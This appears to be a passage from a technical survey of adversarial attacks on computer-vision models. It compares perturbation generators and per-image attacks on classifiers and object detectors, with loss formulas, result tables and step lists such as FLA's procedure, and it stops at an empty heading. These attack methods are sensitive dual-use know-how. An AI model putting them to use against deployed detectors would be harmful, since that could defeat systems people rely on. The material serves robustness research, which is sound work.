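- New images: the test images are fresh draws from $P$, and nothing else changes.
- A new dataset: the test images come from another source, such as photographs after training on comics.
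- A new task: the network outputs something else, such as boxes instead of one label, so $\ell$ has to change too.
- A new network: another network $g$ replaces $f$.

People expect any trained network to generalise to new images from the same source as its training images, because the average loss on the training images estimates the loss on the new ones, and the estimate improves as the training sample grows. This argument does not cover a new dataset, task or network. For example, running more photographs through the training network $f$ gives no information about how another network $g$ responds to the same perturbation, except where $f$ and $g$ work alike.

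Because a per-image attack optimises on every image it alters, its transfer results concern new networks and tasks, not new images. A generator's results can mix changes of image, dataset, task and network.

The usual labels don't distinguish these settings well. In *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) call an attack "black-box" if either the network or the dataset is new. "Extreme black-box" has two meanings in the papers below. In one, even the surrogate's training data differ from the target's. In the other, the classifier, dataset and task are all new, but the task changes only from predicting several labels per image to predicting one.

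### Changing one thing at a time

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, ran experiments that separate several of these effects. Their method (LTP) trains a generator through a frozen ImageNet classifier without using its class scores. It maximises the squared distance between the clean and altered features at one layer $l$ in the middle of the network:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_F^2$$

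The subscript $F$ means the distance covers every entry of the feature map. The generator outputs a whole image, and a final step clips each colour value so that it differs from the original by no more than the budget. Unlike UEA's feature loss, this loss weights every position equally and does not use a random map as its target.

Nakka and Salzmann chose a middle layer after visualising the filters of several networks. Filters near the input respond to colours and edges, and disturbing them took larger perturbations. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and are specific to the task. Filters in the middle layers respond to textures and look similar across different architectures.

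They trained generators through five classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet152, Inception-v3, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet) with an L-infinity budget of 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. They then measured the fooling rate, the share of 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs whose predicted label changed. The ranges below cover the five surrogates or, for new networks, all twenty pairs of surrogate and target:

| What is new | Generator's training images | GAP | LTP |
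|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | ImageNet | 96.5–99.9% | 99.3–99.7% |
| Dataset | Comics | 97.6–99.8% | 98.8–99.7% |
| Dataset | Chest X-rays | 27.0–81.3% | 62.8–96.4% |
| Network | ImageNet | 41.7–94.9% | 46.6–99.4% |

Training on comics instead of photographs barely lowered the fooling rate, while training on X-rays lowered it a great deal. Fooling rates also fell sharply on networks not used in training, but the drop varied widely between pairs of networks. An LTP generator trained against VGG-16 fooled Inception-v3 on 46.6% of the images, and one trained against DenseNet121 fooled VGG-16 on 99.4%. More data did not eliminate the drop, as fooling rates on other networks levelled off after about 5,000 training images, although ImageNet has 1.2 million.

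The surrogate and the target may also have learned from different datasets. Nakka and Salzmann tested this by attacking ImageNet classifiers using a surrogate trained to diagnose chest X-rays. LTP's average fooling rate was 68.5%. Even with this surrogate, X-rays were the worst images for training the generator, with a fooling rate of 60.4%, compared with 70.3% for 40,000 comics. It seems more important for the generator's training images to resemble the images it will alter than the images the surrogate learned from.

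### From ImageNet classifiers to SSD

Nakka and Salzmann then tried the same kind of generator on four SSD object detectors, with the budget raised to 16. On the clean PASCAL VOC test images, mAP was 68.1% with a VGG-16 backbone, 66.1% with ResNet-50, 61.1% with EfficientNet and 55.4% with MobileNet-v3. The table gives the four detectors' mean mAP on images altered by generators trained on ImageNet photographs. CDA is an earlier generator whose loss compares the class scores of the altered image with those of the clean one.

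| Surrogate classifier | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| VGG-16 | 12.6% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| ResNet152 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 13.0% | 16.2% | 14.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 14.4% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 19.2% | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Mean of the five | 14.5% | 14.4% | 9.3% |

None of these generators had been trained with an object detector or on PASCAL VOC images, yet all of them eliminated most of the detectors' performance. The best surrogate was DenseNet121, an architecture none of the detectors uses. LTP lowered the score of the VGG-16 version of SSD to 4.7% with DenseNet121 as the surrogate and to 8.3% with a VGG-16. Strong transfer therefore didn't require a shared backbone architecture here, though the detectors' backbones may have been pretrained on ImageNet, the same photographs the surrogates learned from.

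The feature loss did better on average, but worse than CDA with the VGG-16 surrogate and worse than GAP with Inception-v3. Its advantage was clearer when the generator was trained on comics, which worsened GAP's mean result from 14.5% to 22.2% and CDA's from 14.4% to 21.1%, but LTP's only from 9.3% to 10.0%. Much of the feature loss's benefit may come from tolerating a new dataset rather than a new task.

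GAP's result is more surprising because its loss uses only class scores, yet it removed 77% of the detectors' mAP. In the TransRPN experiments, a per-image attack on confidence scores with a similar budget removed only 15% to 38% when the detector changed. One possible reason is that a per-image attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate around a single image, whereas a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of images, and these may also work on other networks. The surrogates and detectors differ too much between the two papers to confirm this. Nakka and Salzmann's detector comparison also does not include random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the budget of 16 alone.

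### GAMA and the use of CLIP

An ImageNet classifier gives each picture one label, but most scenes contain several objects. Aich and colleagues therefore trained GAMA through multi-label classifiers, which list every class present in an image. They also used CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of $K$ numbers, and matching images and captions get similar lists.

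Write $z$ and $\hat z$ for the surrogate's features of the clean and altered images, $c_{\text{img}}$ for CLIP's description of the clean image and $c_{\text{txt}}$ for its description of a sentence that does not fit the image. The generator minimises

$$L = \cos(z, \hat z) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{K}\|c_{\text{img}} - \hat z\|_2^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{K}\Big(\|\hat z - c_{\text{txt}}\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ m - \|\hat z - z\|_2\big)\Big)$$

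The cosine term makes the altered features unlike the clean ones. The second term pushes the altered features away from CLIP's description of the clean image. The last bracket pulls them towards the unsuitable sentence and keeps them at least a margin $m$ from the clean features.

To find the sentence, Aich and colleagues:

1. Combined the dataset's classes in pairs, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog", and kept only pairs that occur together in real images.
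2. Ran every sentence through CLIP once, before training.
3. Drew a random set of these sentences during training and chose the one least similar to the image.

For a photograph of a sofa and a bottle, the choice might be "car and bicycle". CLIP plays no part once training ends.

The distance between $\hat z$ and a CLIP description is hard to interpret, because nothing in the surrogate's training aligns its feature coordinates with CLIP's. The description may therefore serve mainly as an arbitrary target for the features, much like UEA's random map. Aich and colleagues found in their ablation that each term made the attack on classifiers stronger, but they removed whole terms, which doesn't show whether the descriptions' meaning matters. Replacing the descriptions with random vectors would test this.

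For object detection, they trained the generators on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 10 and attacked detectors trained on COCO. With a ResNet152 surrogate, the mAPs at an IoU threshold of 0.5 were:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.582 | 0.554 | 0.607 | 0.633 |
| GAP | 0.389 | 0.362 | 0.363 | 0.408 |
| CDA | 0.305 | 0.274 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
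| LTP | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| BIA | 0.321 | 0.275 | 0.205 | 0.256 |
| GAMA | 0.172 | 0.138 | 0.080 | 0.095 |

RetinaNet is a one-stage detector, and Deformable DETR is a later version of DETR. BIA is an earlier generator that minimises the same cosine similarity as GAMA's first term, so the difference between the last two rows is a rough measure of CLIP's contribution. Using a VGG19 surrogate raised GAMA's mean mAP over the four detectors from 0.121 to 0.170.

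The two transformer detectors lost more of their clean mAP than the convolutional ones. Under GAMA, DETR kept 13% and Faster R-CNN kept 30%. With the VGG19 surrogate, DETR kept 19% and Faster R-CNN kept 40%. A generator trained only on convolutional classifiers can therefore transfer well to DETR, at least when DETR has a convolutional backbone.

LTP did worse than CDA on all four detectors, whereas Nakka and Salzmann had found LTP better on average. Aich and colleagues saw a similar drop in LTP's results on classifiers and suggest that its hand-picked layer suits ImageNet but not other training data. The budgets, surrogates and detectors also changed between the two papers, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

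### Contrasting patches in LPD-Attack

The same group (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) took another approach to scenes with several objects in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*. They kept the multi-label surrogates and the budget of 10 but did not use CLIP. Their LPD-Attack adds two losses. One is the mean squared distance between clean and altered features, much as in LTP but averaged over several middle layers. The other compares patches, each of which is the list of feature values at one position of a layer.

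Take a patch $q$ from the altered image, the clean patch $u_0$ at the same position, and $R$ clean patches $u_1, \dots, u_R$ from other positions. For one layer, the patch loss is

$$L_{\text{patch}} = -\log \frac{e^{q^\top u_0/\tau}}{e^{q^\top u_0/\tau} + \sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{q^\top u_r/\tau}}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when $q$ resembles the clean patch at its own position more than it resembles the other patches. The attack maximises the loss, which lowers the fraction. Aich and colleagues used 128 other patches and set the scaling constant $\tau$ to 0.07.

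Suppose the image shows a person beside a bicycle, $q$ lies on the person's head, and $\tau$ is 1. Before the attack, the product $q^\top u$ is 2 for the clean head patch and 0 for a tyre patch and a road patch. The fraction is $e^2/(e^2+2) = 0.79$ and the loss is 0.24. If the perturbation makes the head's features look like the tyre's, the products become 0, 2 and 0. The fraction drops to 0.11 and the loss rises to 2.24. LTP's loss would reflect only the change in the head patch's features, whereas the patch loss also increases as they become more like features from elsewhere in the scene.

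The loss works best when an image's patches differ, so Aich and colleagues wanted images with several objects. In a photograph of clear sky, the patches all look alike and the loss provides little training signal. Several objects aren't strictly necessary, since a bicycle's tyre looks different from its frame. They trained only on PASCAL VOC and COCO, so their results don't isolate the benefit of multi-object scenes.

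The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient of the loss, which would lower the loss and keep every patch similar to its clean version. The sign must be a misprint if the results are right. The targeted version is harder to explain. As described in the text, it minimises the whole sum, including the patch loss, which would again keep each patch similar to its clean version. In the one targeted test, LPD-Attack scored 35.00% and GAP 34.58%.

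Aich and colleagues tested LPD-Attack only on classifiers, so its effect on object detectors is unknown. On classifiers, its advantage over LTP was almost entirely in transfer. With generators trained on PASCAL VOC, LPD-Attack reduced the surrogates' mean accuracy on that dataset's test images to 52.7%, and LTP reduced it to 53.7%. On ImageNet classifiers, they reduced mean accuracy to 45.1% and 69.9% respectively.

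That larger difference looks doubtful next to the GAMA results. Both papers tested LTP on the same six ImageNet classifiers, with the same budget, training datasets and surrogate architectures, but they got very different accuracies:

| Attack | PASCAL VOC, ResNet152 surrogate | COCO, DenseNet169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| LTP, as run for LPD-Attack | 69.9% | 42.4% |
| LTP, as run for GAMA | 43.6% | 29.5% |
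| LPD-Attack | 45.1% | 27.5% |
| GAMA | 22.4% | 12.0% |

LPD-Attack is slightly worse than the GAMA version of LTP in one column and slightly better in the other. Some of the difference may come from training details. For example, Aich and colleagues changed the generator's activation function for LPD-Attack. Rebuilding a baseline changed its score by up to 26 percentage points, more than most of the improvements these papers report. GAMA leads both versions of LTP by a large margin.

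### One pattern for every image

A generator's output need not depend much on the input image. In the linear toy case, a single pattern was best for every image, and the patterns from Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks varied little between images.

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, report the same for LTP and BIA. When trained through VGG-16, both covered different photographs with the same circular texture. They also found that LTP strongly disturbed only one of the attacked layer's 512 channels (which they call "neurons") and left about 83% largely unaffected. The eight most disturbed channels all respond to similar circular textures.

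The squared distance in LTP's loss may contribute to this. Shifting one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while shifting a hundred channels by 0.5 each adds 25. With a limited budget, the loss therefore favours concentrating on the channels that the generator can move furthest. This can't be the full explanation, because BIA uses cosine similarity and shows the same circular texture.

Nakka and Alahi's evidence for a single pattern is a set of example images and a histogram. They don't measure how similar the perturbations are across a whole test set. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) write in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that their generator instead adapts its perturbation to each input. The architecture allows this, but checking whether it happens requires measuring the outputs.

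### A generator for each neuron

NAT responds to the narrow pattern by training one generator per channel. Generator $j$ maximises the LTP distance for channel $j$ alone:

$$L_j = \|f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x')\|_2^2$$

Nakka and Alahi trained all 512 generators on about 3% of ImageNet, at 15 minutes each. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled a separate classifier, DenseNet121, and trained the best 40 on the full dataset. If every run made the same number of passes over its data, the 512 short runs take about as much training as 16 full ones. With the 40 full runs added, NAT needs roughly 56 times the training of a single generator.

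They tested it on 41 ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10. The mean fooling rates were:

| Target classifiers | LTP | BIA | NAT, one generator | NAT, best of 10 | NAT, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 71.5% | 64.8% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or other | 35.4% | 32.7% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Only the column for one generator is a fair comparison with LTP and BIA, which had one attempt each. The last two columns count an attack as successful if any of 10 or 40 altered versions of an image fools the classifier. An attacker who tries several versions also has to find out which one worked, and that requires some access to the target. DenseNet121 was used to choose the generators and is also one of the 41 targets. This probably matters little, since choosing them with VGG-16 instead lowered the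 best-of-40 rates by about two points or less.

Each of NAT's 40 generators has its own texture, tied to its channel, but the paper's examples don't show that any generator adapts its texture to the image. NAT may therefore amount to 40 nearly universal patterns. These would still be useful together, since no generator was best on every target.

LTP's fooling rates also weaken the idea that different models share middle-layer features. Its VGG-16 generator fooled transformers 15.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for GAP. GAMA's success against DETR may therefore not extend to detectors with transformer backbones. NAT has no detection results that could test this.

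Nakka and Alahi tested LTP with the generators that Nakka and Salzmann had released. They measured a fooling rate of 68.5% on ResNet152, close to the 68.4% in the original paper. The two rebuilt versions of LTP did not match the original.

### Generators that output universal perturbations

If a generator produces nearly the same pattern for every image, an attacker could train it to output a single pattern, as in the universal version of GAP. A later method, RHP, makes perturbations more uniform by adding a layer to the generator that forces them into regular regions, such as horizontal or vertical stripes.

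Nakka and Salzmann compared RHP with other generators on adversarially trained classifiers, with a budget of 16. RHP, which produces a universal pattern, raised the error rate by 25.1 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on its surrogate. GAP, CDA and LTP, which take the image as input and so can adapt to it, raised it by 27.2, 25.6 and 33.7 points respectively. RHP thus did about as well as GAP and CDA, though its results used different surrogates from the rest.

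Neither Nakka and Salzmann's tests on SSD nor GAMA's tests on COCO detectors include a generator built for universal perturbations. A comparison with one would be informative because an object detector's output depends on where the objects are. A pattern that repeats across the whole image covers every object, but it also perturbs empty background. An image-specific perturbation could concentrate on the objects, but no result here shows whether generators learn to do this.

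### Swapping perturbations between images

One could test directly whether a generator adapts to its input by adding one image's perturbation to another:

1. Alter every test image and save each perturbation, $\delta_i = x_i' - x_i$.
2. Measure the detector's mAP on the altered images.
3. Shuffle the perturbations so that each image gets one made for a different image, and clip any values that leave the valid range.
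4. Measure the mAP again and calculate how much of the damage remains:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{swapped}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose the clean mAP is 0.60 and the generator lowers it to 0.10. If swapped perturbations lower it to 0.15, they keep 90% of the damage, so the generator is effectively universal. If they lower it only to 0.55, they keep 10%, so the perturbations depend on the image.

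This test is better than comparing perturbations pixel by pixel, because two copies of a striped pattern can be equally effective and still look unrelated in that comparison if one is shifted by half a stripe. On an object detector, a low share could mean that the generator chooses a different pattern for each image, or that it places the same pattern over the objects in each image. Repeating the swap between images with objects in similar positions would help to separate these two causes.

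None of the papers on LTP, GAMA, LPD-Attack and NAT appears to report this check, though someone may have run it elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with their per-image attack on face detectors. When they reused a perturbation on the following video frames, it lost much of its effect, even though the frames were similar. If a generator outputs the same circular texture for every image, reusing its output on another image should reduce the effect very little.

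### Generators against per-image attacks

A per-image attack should do better than a generator on the surrogate, because it has no amortisation gap, but the order can reverse on a new network. Naseer and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the difficult task of making a classifier output a chosen class. Their generator, TTP, makes the surrogate's outputs for altered images resemble its outputs for real photographs of that class. With a VGG19 surrogate, the per-image attack PGD reached the chosen class 95.7% of the time on the surrogate and 0.3% on ResNet50. The best per-image attack in the comparison reached 3.2% on ResNet50, while the generators GAP and TTP reached 15.8% and 42.9%. Neither generator beat the best per-image attacks on the surrogate.

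Per-image attacks have improved since then. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) sorted more than a hundred transfer attacks into six categories, one of which is attacks that train a generator. They set up a benchmark because many papers had compared new methods with weak baselines, a concern that the two versions of LTP support. The benchmark tests untargeted attacks on 1,000 images, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and, for iterative attacks, ten steps. It mainly compares attacks within each category, but its shared settings also provide much stronger per-image baselines for generators.

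Iterated FGSM, the plain per-image method, fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of the benchmark's images, Inception-v3 on 17.7% and the transformer Swin on 15.7%. GRA, a more recent method that also uses gradients, fooled them on 84.6%, 81.9% and 70.9%. If a generator beats only iterated FGSM or PGD, that is therefore not enough to conclude that amortisation helps transfer.

Generator results from other papers are only roughly comparable with these, since the surrogates, images and measures of success differ. With a ResNet152 surrogate and a smaller budget of 10, LTP fooled VGG-16 on 99.1% of images and Inception-v3 on 74.9%, about the level of GRA. Against Swin, generators trained through VGG-16 were far behind, at 17.9% for LTP and 28.8% for a single NAT generator. The older surrogate and smaller budget could explain part of that difference, but measuring how much would require running both kinds of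 attack under the benchmark's settings. The benchmark covers image classifiers, so even a clear result there would not establish which kind of attack works better on object detectors.

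## What changes to small regions reveal about object detectors

A perturbation that changes every pixel slightly shows that an object detector is fragile, but not which parts of the image it is fragile to. Descriptions of these attacks often add that detectors are sensitive to changes in small regions, which can mean any of three claims:

- The on-object claim: faint changes are enough to make the detector fail, even if they all fall on the object.
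- The background claim: faint changes are enough, even if none of them falls on the object.
- The patch claim: changes of any strength are enough, even if they all lie inside one small patch.

A mask $M$ makes the difference exact. It is 1 at every pixel the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. For faint changes with an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the altered image is

$$x' = x + M \circ \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

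where $M$ covers either the objects or everything except the objects. For a patch, Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, use

$$x' = (1 - M) \circ x + M \circ x''$$

where $x''$ can be any image at all and $M$ covers one small region.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A detector that ignored the background completely could still fail under faint changes to the object. In the linear model, a faint change with a budget of 16/255 moves every value by 0.063, while a patch can move a mid-grey value by 0.5. If all the weights have the same size, the patch has to cover about an eighth of the image to have the same effect. If a patch covering 1% of the image succeeds, then either the detector's sensitivity is concentrated there or the linear model does not hold for such large changes.

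### How distant pixels reach a box

The receptive field of a feature is the set of input pixels that can affect it. After one convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, each feature depends on a square 3 pixels wide, and after two layers the square is 5 pixels wide. Each pooling layer halves the width and height of the grid, which doubles the number of pixels that every later layer adds to the receptive field's width. In VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide at the last convolutional layer, and the proposal network of Faster R-CNN widens it to 228. If a bird fills a box of 50 × 50 pixels, about 95% of the pixels that can affect its proposal score lie outside that box.

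Detectors learn during training to use the pixels around an object because those pixels help identify it. Water around a blurry shape, for example, makes "boat" more likely. A detector that learns this will be more accurate on ordinary photographs, but it will also respond when an attacker changes the water.

The pixels in a receptive field don't all affect the output equally. With two layers of 3-wide filters along a line, the middle pixel can reach the output by three paths, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. A pixel's influence therefore tends to fall with distance from the centre, well before the theoretical edge of the receptive field. In DETR, the receptive field is the whole image, and the attention weights determine how much a distant pixel matters.

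The receptive field also limits how many features one patch can disturb. Xiang and Mittal give the number along each side as

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the receptive field and $s$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring features. A 32-pixel patch with $r = 228$ and $s = 16$ can disturb 17 × 17 features, or 12% of a 60 × 40 grid, although it covers less than 0.2% of a 1000 × 600 image. With a receptive field of 33 pixels, it could disturb only 4 × 4.

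Xiang and Mittal distinguish patches over the object, close to it and far from it. Patches that don't cover the object can only work through the receptive field, so what counts as "far" depends on the detector. If the receptive field is 228 pixels wide, a patch 150 pixels from the centre of an object cannot affect a feature at that centre, but it can if the network is much deeper.

### Faint changes on the object

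Lu and colleagues also ran an early test of the on-object claim with their single photographs of a stop sign and a face. When they confined the small changes to the sign, Faster R-CNN labelled it a vase. They hid the face by changing only the face region, but this took slightly larger changes than attacking the whole image.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Local Attack*, tested the idea on whole datasets. Their per-image attack (FLA) targets CenterNet, a detector without anchors that locates each object by its centre point. Attacking only the centre points failed, because neighbouring points took over with the same class and almost the same box. FLA therefore attacks the neighbours as well:

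1. Collect the centre points and neighbouring points that the detector still assigns to the right class.
2. Draw a square around each point. Together, the squares form the mask.
3. For each class, compute the gradient of the classification loss over its points and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1. Add up the gradients of all classes.
4. Take the sign of the sum, set it to zero outside the mask and change the image by one small step.
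5. Drop the points that the detector now misclassifies, and repeat.

FLA usually takes 10 to 50 rounds. It eliminated most of the detector's performance while leaving most pixels alone:

| CenterNet backbone | Dataset | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PASCAL VOC | 0.67 | 0.07 | 30% |
| DLA-34 | PASCAL VOC | 0.77 | 0.06 | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | COCO | 0.29 | 0.006 | 38% |
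| DLA-34 | COCO | 0.38 | 0.008 | 36% |

Liao and colleagues also varied the size of the squares for the ResNet-18 version on COCO. The attack grew stronger up to a size setting of 16, after which its success stayed level or fell slightly, even though larger squares let it change more pixels. This is good evidence that the attack can make CenterNet fail without changing most of the background. But a third of an image is not a small region, and this isn't a strict test of the on-object claim, because a square around a small object also covers some of its surroundings.

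FLA's changes were also stronger where they occurred. Its root-mean-square change over the whole image was 0.0059 on PASCAL VOC with ResNet-18, compared with 0.003 for DAG, which Liao and colleagues ran on Faster R-CNN. If all of FLA's change falls inside a mask covering 30% of the pixels, the root-mean-square change there is $0.0059/\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.011$, more than three times DAG's.

The share of pixels changed is an unreliable measure. Liao and colleagues report more than 99% for DAG, while Yahn and colleagues report 49% for the same attack. Rounding may explain the difference. The average change that Xie and colleagues reported for DAG, 0.0015, is about 0.4 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the image with whole-number colour values would remove many of the changes.

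Changes to small regions harmed some detectors much more than others. Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on CenterNet with DLA-34, saved the images as JPEGs and ran other detectors on them. On COCO, the mAP of CornerNet, which also locates objects by key points, fell from 0.43 to 0.13. On PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN fell only from 0.71 to 0.51 and SSD300 from 0.77 to 0.66. All of these detectors have to detect the same objects, so the exact pattern of the changes must matter as well as their location.

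### Steering a perturbation towards objects

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) steers changes towards objects with a weight instead of a mask. Its per-image attack, LGP, minimises a fooling loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Near an object, LGP multiplies the penalty by the distance from the centre of the object's box, divided by the box's diagonal. Ignoring a constant, the weight is 0 at the centre, 0.5 at a corner of the box and 1 in the background. Because changes to the object are penalised less, the attack makes more of them.

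The weight made the attack stronger. With an equal penalty everywhere, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 2.8% for Faster R-CNN and 11.5% for Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector that draws tilted boxes on aerial photographs. Adding the weight lowered these figures to 1.8% and 5.7%, and updating the weighted regions as objects vanished lowered them further, to 1.5% and 4.0%.

The weight lowers the penalty near objects, which lets the attack change more, so we can't conclude that object pixels matter more. Distortion grew with each step. On Faster R-CNN, FID, which measures how far a set of images has drifted from the originals, rose from 1.12 to 1.57 and then to 1.96. When Li and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with ordinary clipping over the whole image, mAP fell further, to 1.1%, apparently on the same detector, and their main image quality score improved. At least in that comparison,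 changes to the background helped the attack.

The most useful evidence is a single sentence about masks. Li and colleagues kept only the part of each perturbation that fell on objects and measured Oriented R-CNN again. Its mAP on clean images is 83.3%. The last column is the share of the lost mAP that remained after masking:

| Attack | mAP, whole perturbation | mAP, objects only | Damage kept |
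|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on box positions | 10.0% | 54.4% | 39% |
| LGP | 4.0% | 19.0% | 81% |

The PGD row is more informative because PGD does not favour objects. More than half of that attack's damage depended on changes to the background. LGP kept most of its damage, as expected given that the weight had already concentrated its changes on the objects.

However, the test doesn't refute the on-object claim. Li and colleagues write that a mask could "destroy learned perturbations", which suggests that they applied the mask after the optimisation had finished. If PGD had been restricted to the objects from the start, it might have found a better pattern there, as FLA did on CenterNet. The result also comes from aerial photographs, where many objects are tiny and the background fills most of the picture.

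### Faint changes in the background

The main test of the background claim is an older paper, *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018). Li, Bian and colleagues placed faint patches around objects and optimised them for each image. They grouped nearby objects and gave each group three patches, placed where the loss had large gradients. Each patch started at a distance of at least 0.2 times the longest side of the largest object and could then grow by a small strip per round, for up to 250 rounds.

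The attack stopped when the signal-to-noise ratio reached 35 decibels for two-stage detectors or 30 for one-stage ones. If this ratio was measured only over the patches, the root-mean-square change inside them was at most about 4.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for two-stage detectors and 8 for one-stage ones.

Li and colleagues used losses with two different aims. Some spoil the correct boxes, by lowering their class scores and shifting their edges. Another creates false boxes in the perturbed background. The table gives the mAP for 2,000 COCO images at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

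| Detector | No attack | Random noise | Spoil correct boxes | Create false boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 48.1% | 50.7% | 41.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-152 | 70.0% | 69.1% | 37.2% | 56.0% | 36.8% |
| SSD, VGG-16 | 48.3% | 47.8% | 36.3% | 26.2% | 24.5% |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 49.0% | 49.6% | 39.5% | 32.7% | 33.3% |

Random noise of the same strength in the same patches did almost nothing, so the damage came from the pattern.

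The last column overstates the evidence for the background claim. A false "person" inside a perturbed patch lowers mAP, but the detector is responding to pixels inside that false box. Only the spoiled boxes show that pixels outside an object can affect its detection. The background patches removed 19% to 47% of the four detectors' mAP through spoiled boxes alone. For SSD, most of the total loss came from false boxes. The background effect is real but much smaller than that of attacks on whole images, which cause near-total failure.

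Two further results fit the receptive-field explanation. The effect shrank steadily as Li and colleagues moved the patches away from the objects. It was also larger for small objects, which leave more of the receptive field to their surroundings. For Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, mAP fell from 19.5% to 4.4% on the smallest quarter of objects, but only from 64.1% to 60.7% on the largest. With ResNet-152, which has many more layers and a wider receptive field, mAP fell from 72.0% to 43.2% even on the largest objects.

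The patches barely transferred to other detectors. Those computed on Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 lowered the mAP of SSD with the same backbone only from 48.3% to 46.7%. The best transfer between different detectors in the study was from YOLOv3 to YOLOv2, whose mAP fell from 46.6% to 39.9%.

The size of the regions is also uncertain. Li and colleagues don't report the share of pixels they changed, and the patches never shrank. The paper sets a minimum distance for the initial patches but describes no rule that stops a growing patch from reaching an object.

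### Patches of any strength

To support the patch claim, Xiang and Mittal cite earlier attacks in which people hid from detectors by wearing T-shirts with printed patterns, and another in which a printed patch hid objects far from it. They build a certified defence against patches in all three positions, but they cite the attacks as a threat and don't measure how far mAP falls. The attacks show that such patches exist, but not how often a patch of a given size and distance works on a given detector.

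Lu and colleagues placed patterns directly over real stop signs, the easiest position for fooling a detector. They optimised one pattern on frames from 12 videos, stopping early for some versions and running much longer for another. Three versions fooled Faster R-CNN when they were inserted into videos digitally. When the researchers printed them and stuck them to a real 30-inch sign, the two milder versions worked only occasionally. The most extreme one worked better, though the researchers suspect that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. Each pattern covered the whole sign, so the experiment shows the effect of a large change to an object rather than of a small patch on it.

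### What transformer detectors add

Most of this evidence concerns convolutional detectors from before 2021. Newer detectors are vulnerable to faint changes across the whole image. In *NumbOD* (2025), Zhou, Li and colleagues lowered the mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 of nine detectors on COCO from 48–61% to at most 5.5%. They argue that perturbing the background often fails to make an attack stronger. But their attack favours fine detail over smooth areas, and fine detail occurs in grass and brickwork as well as on objects. Its success is therefore weak evidence of where the vulnerable pixels are.

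AFOG, Yahn and colleagues' attack on transformer detectors, seems closer to an answer because it learns where to concentrate. It multiplies the perturbation $P$ by an attention map $A$ with one weight per pixel:

$$x' = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x + A \circ P\big)$$

Here $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings every value back within the budget of 0.031, or 8 steps. All the weights start at 1. In each of ten rounds, the attack updates both $A$ and $P$ using the gradient of the same fooling loss, with no information about where the objects are.

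Yahn and colleagues observed that the map usually highlights the main objects first and then spreads into their surroundings, sometimes to unexpected places such as the sky above a boat. In two failed attacks, the map had missed the main object, which in one case was a fire hydrant. These are individual examples, but they suggest that useful pixels lie both on and off the objects.

However, the learned map adds little to AFOG's strength. With equal weights everywhere instead, the mAP left after the attack was on average about 15% higher in relative terms. For DETR, which has a clean mAP of 0.421, a difference of that size would mean ending at about 0.047 instead of 0.041.

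AFOG's final perturbation changes about 97% of pixels, so it is not local. But this figure is weak evidence of where the attack works, because AFOG starts from random noise that already changes almost every pixel. The average change is 0.0155 in the starting noise, which is half the budget, and 0.0173 after the attack on DETR. The share of pixels changed would be the same whether much of the background perturbation is leftover noise with no effect on the detector or is essential to the attack.

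The background claim looks weaker for one transformer detector. Yahn and colleagues cite DBA, an attack aimed mainly at the background, as having almost no effect on a detector with a Swin backbone. They list an mAP of 56.7% after the attack, while their own Swin-L detector scores 56.8% on clean images. The two detectors may be different versions, and a better attack might work. Still, global attention evidently doesn't make every distant pixel useful to an attacker.

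### What a perturbation generator could add

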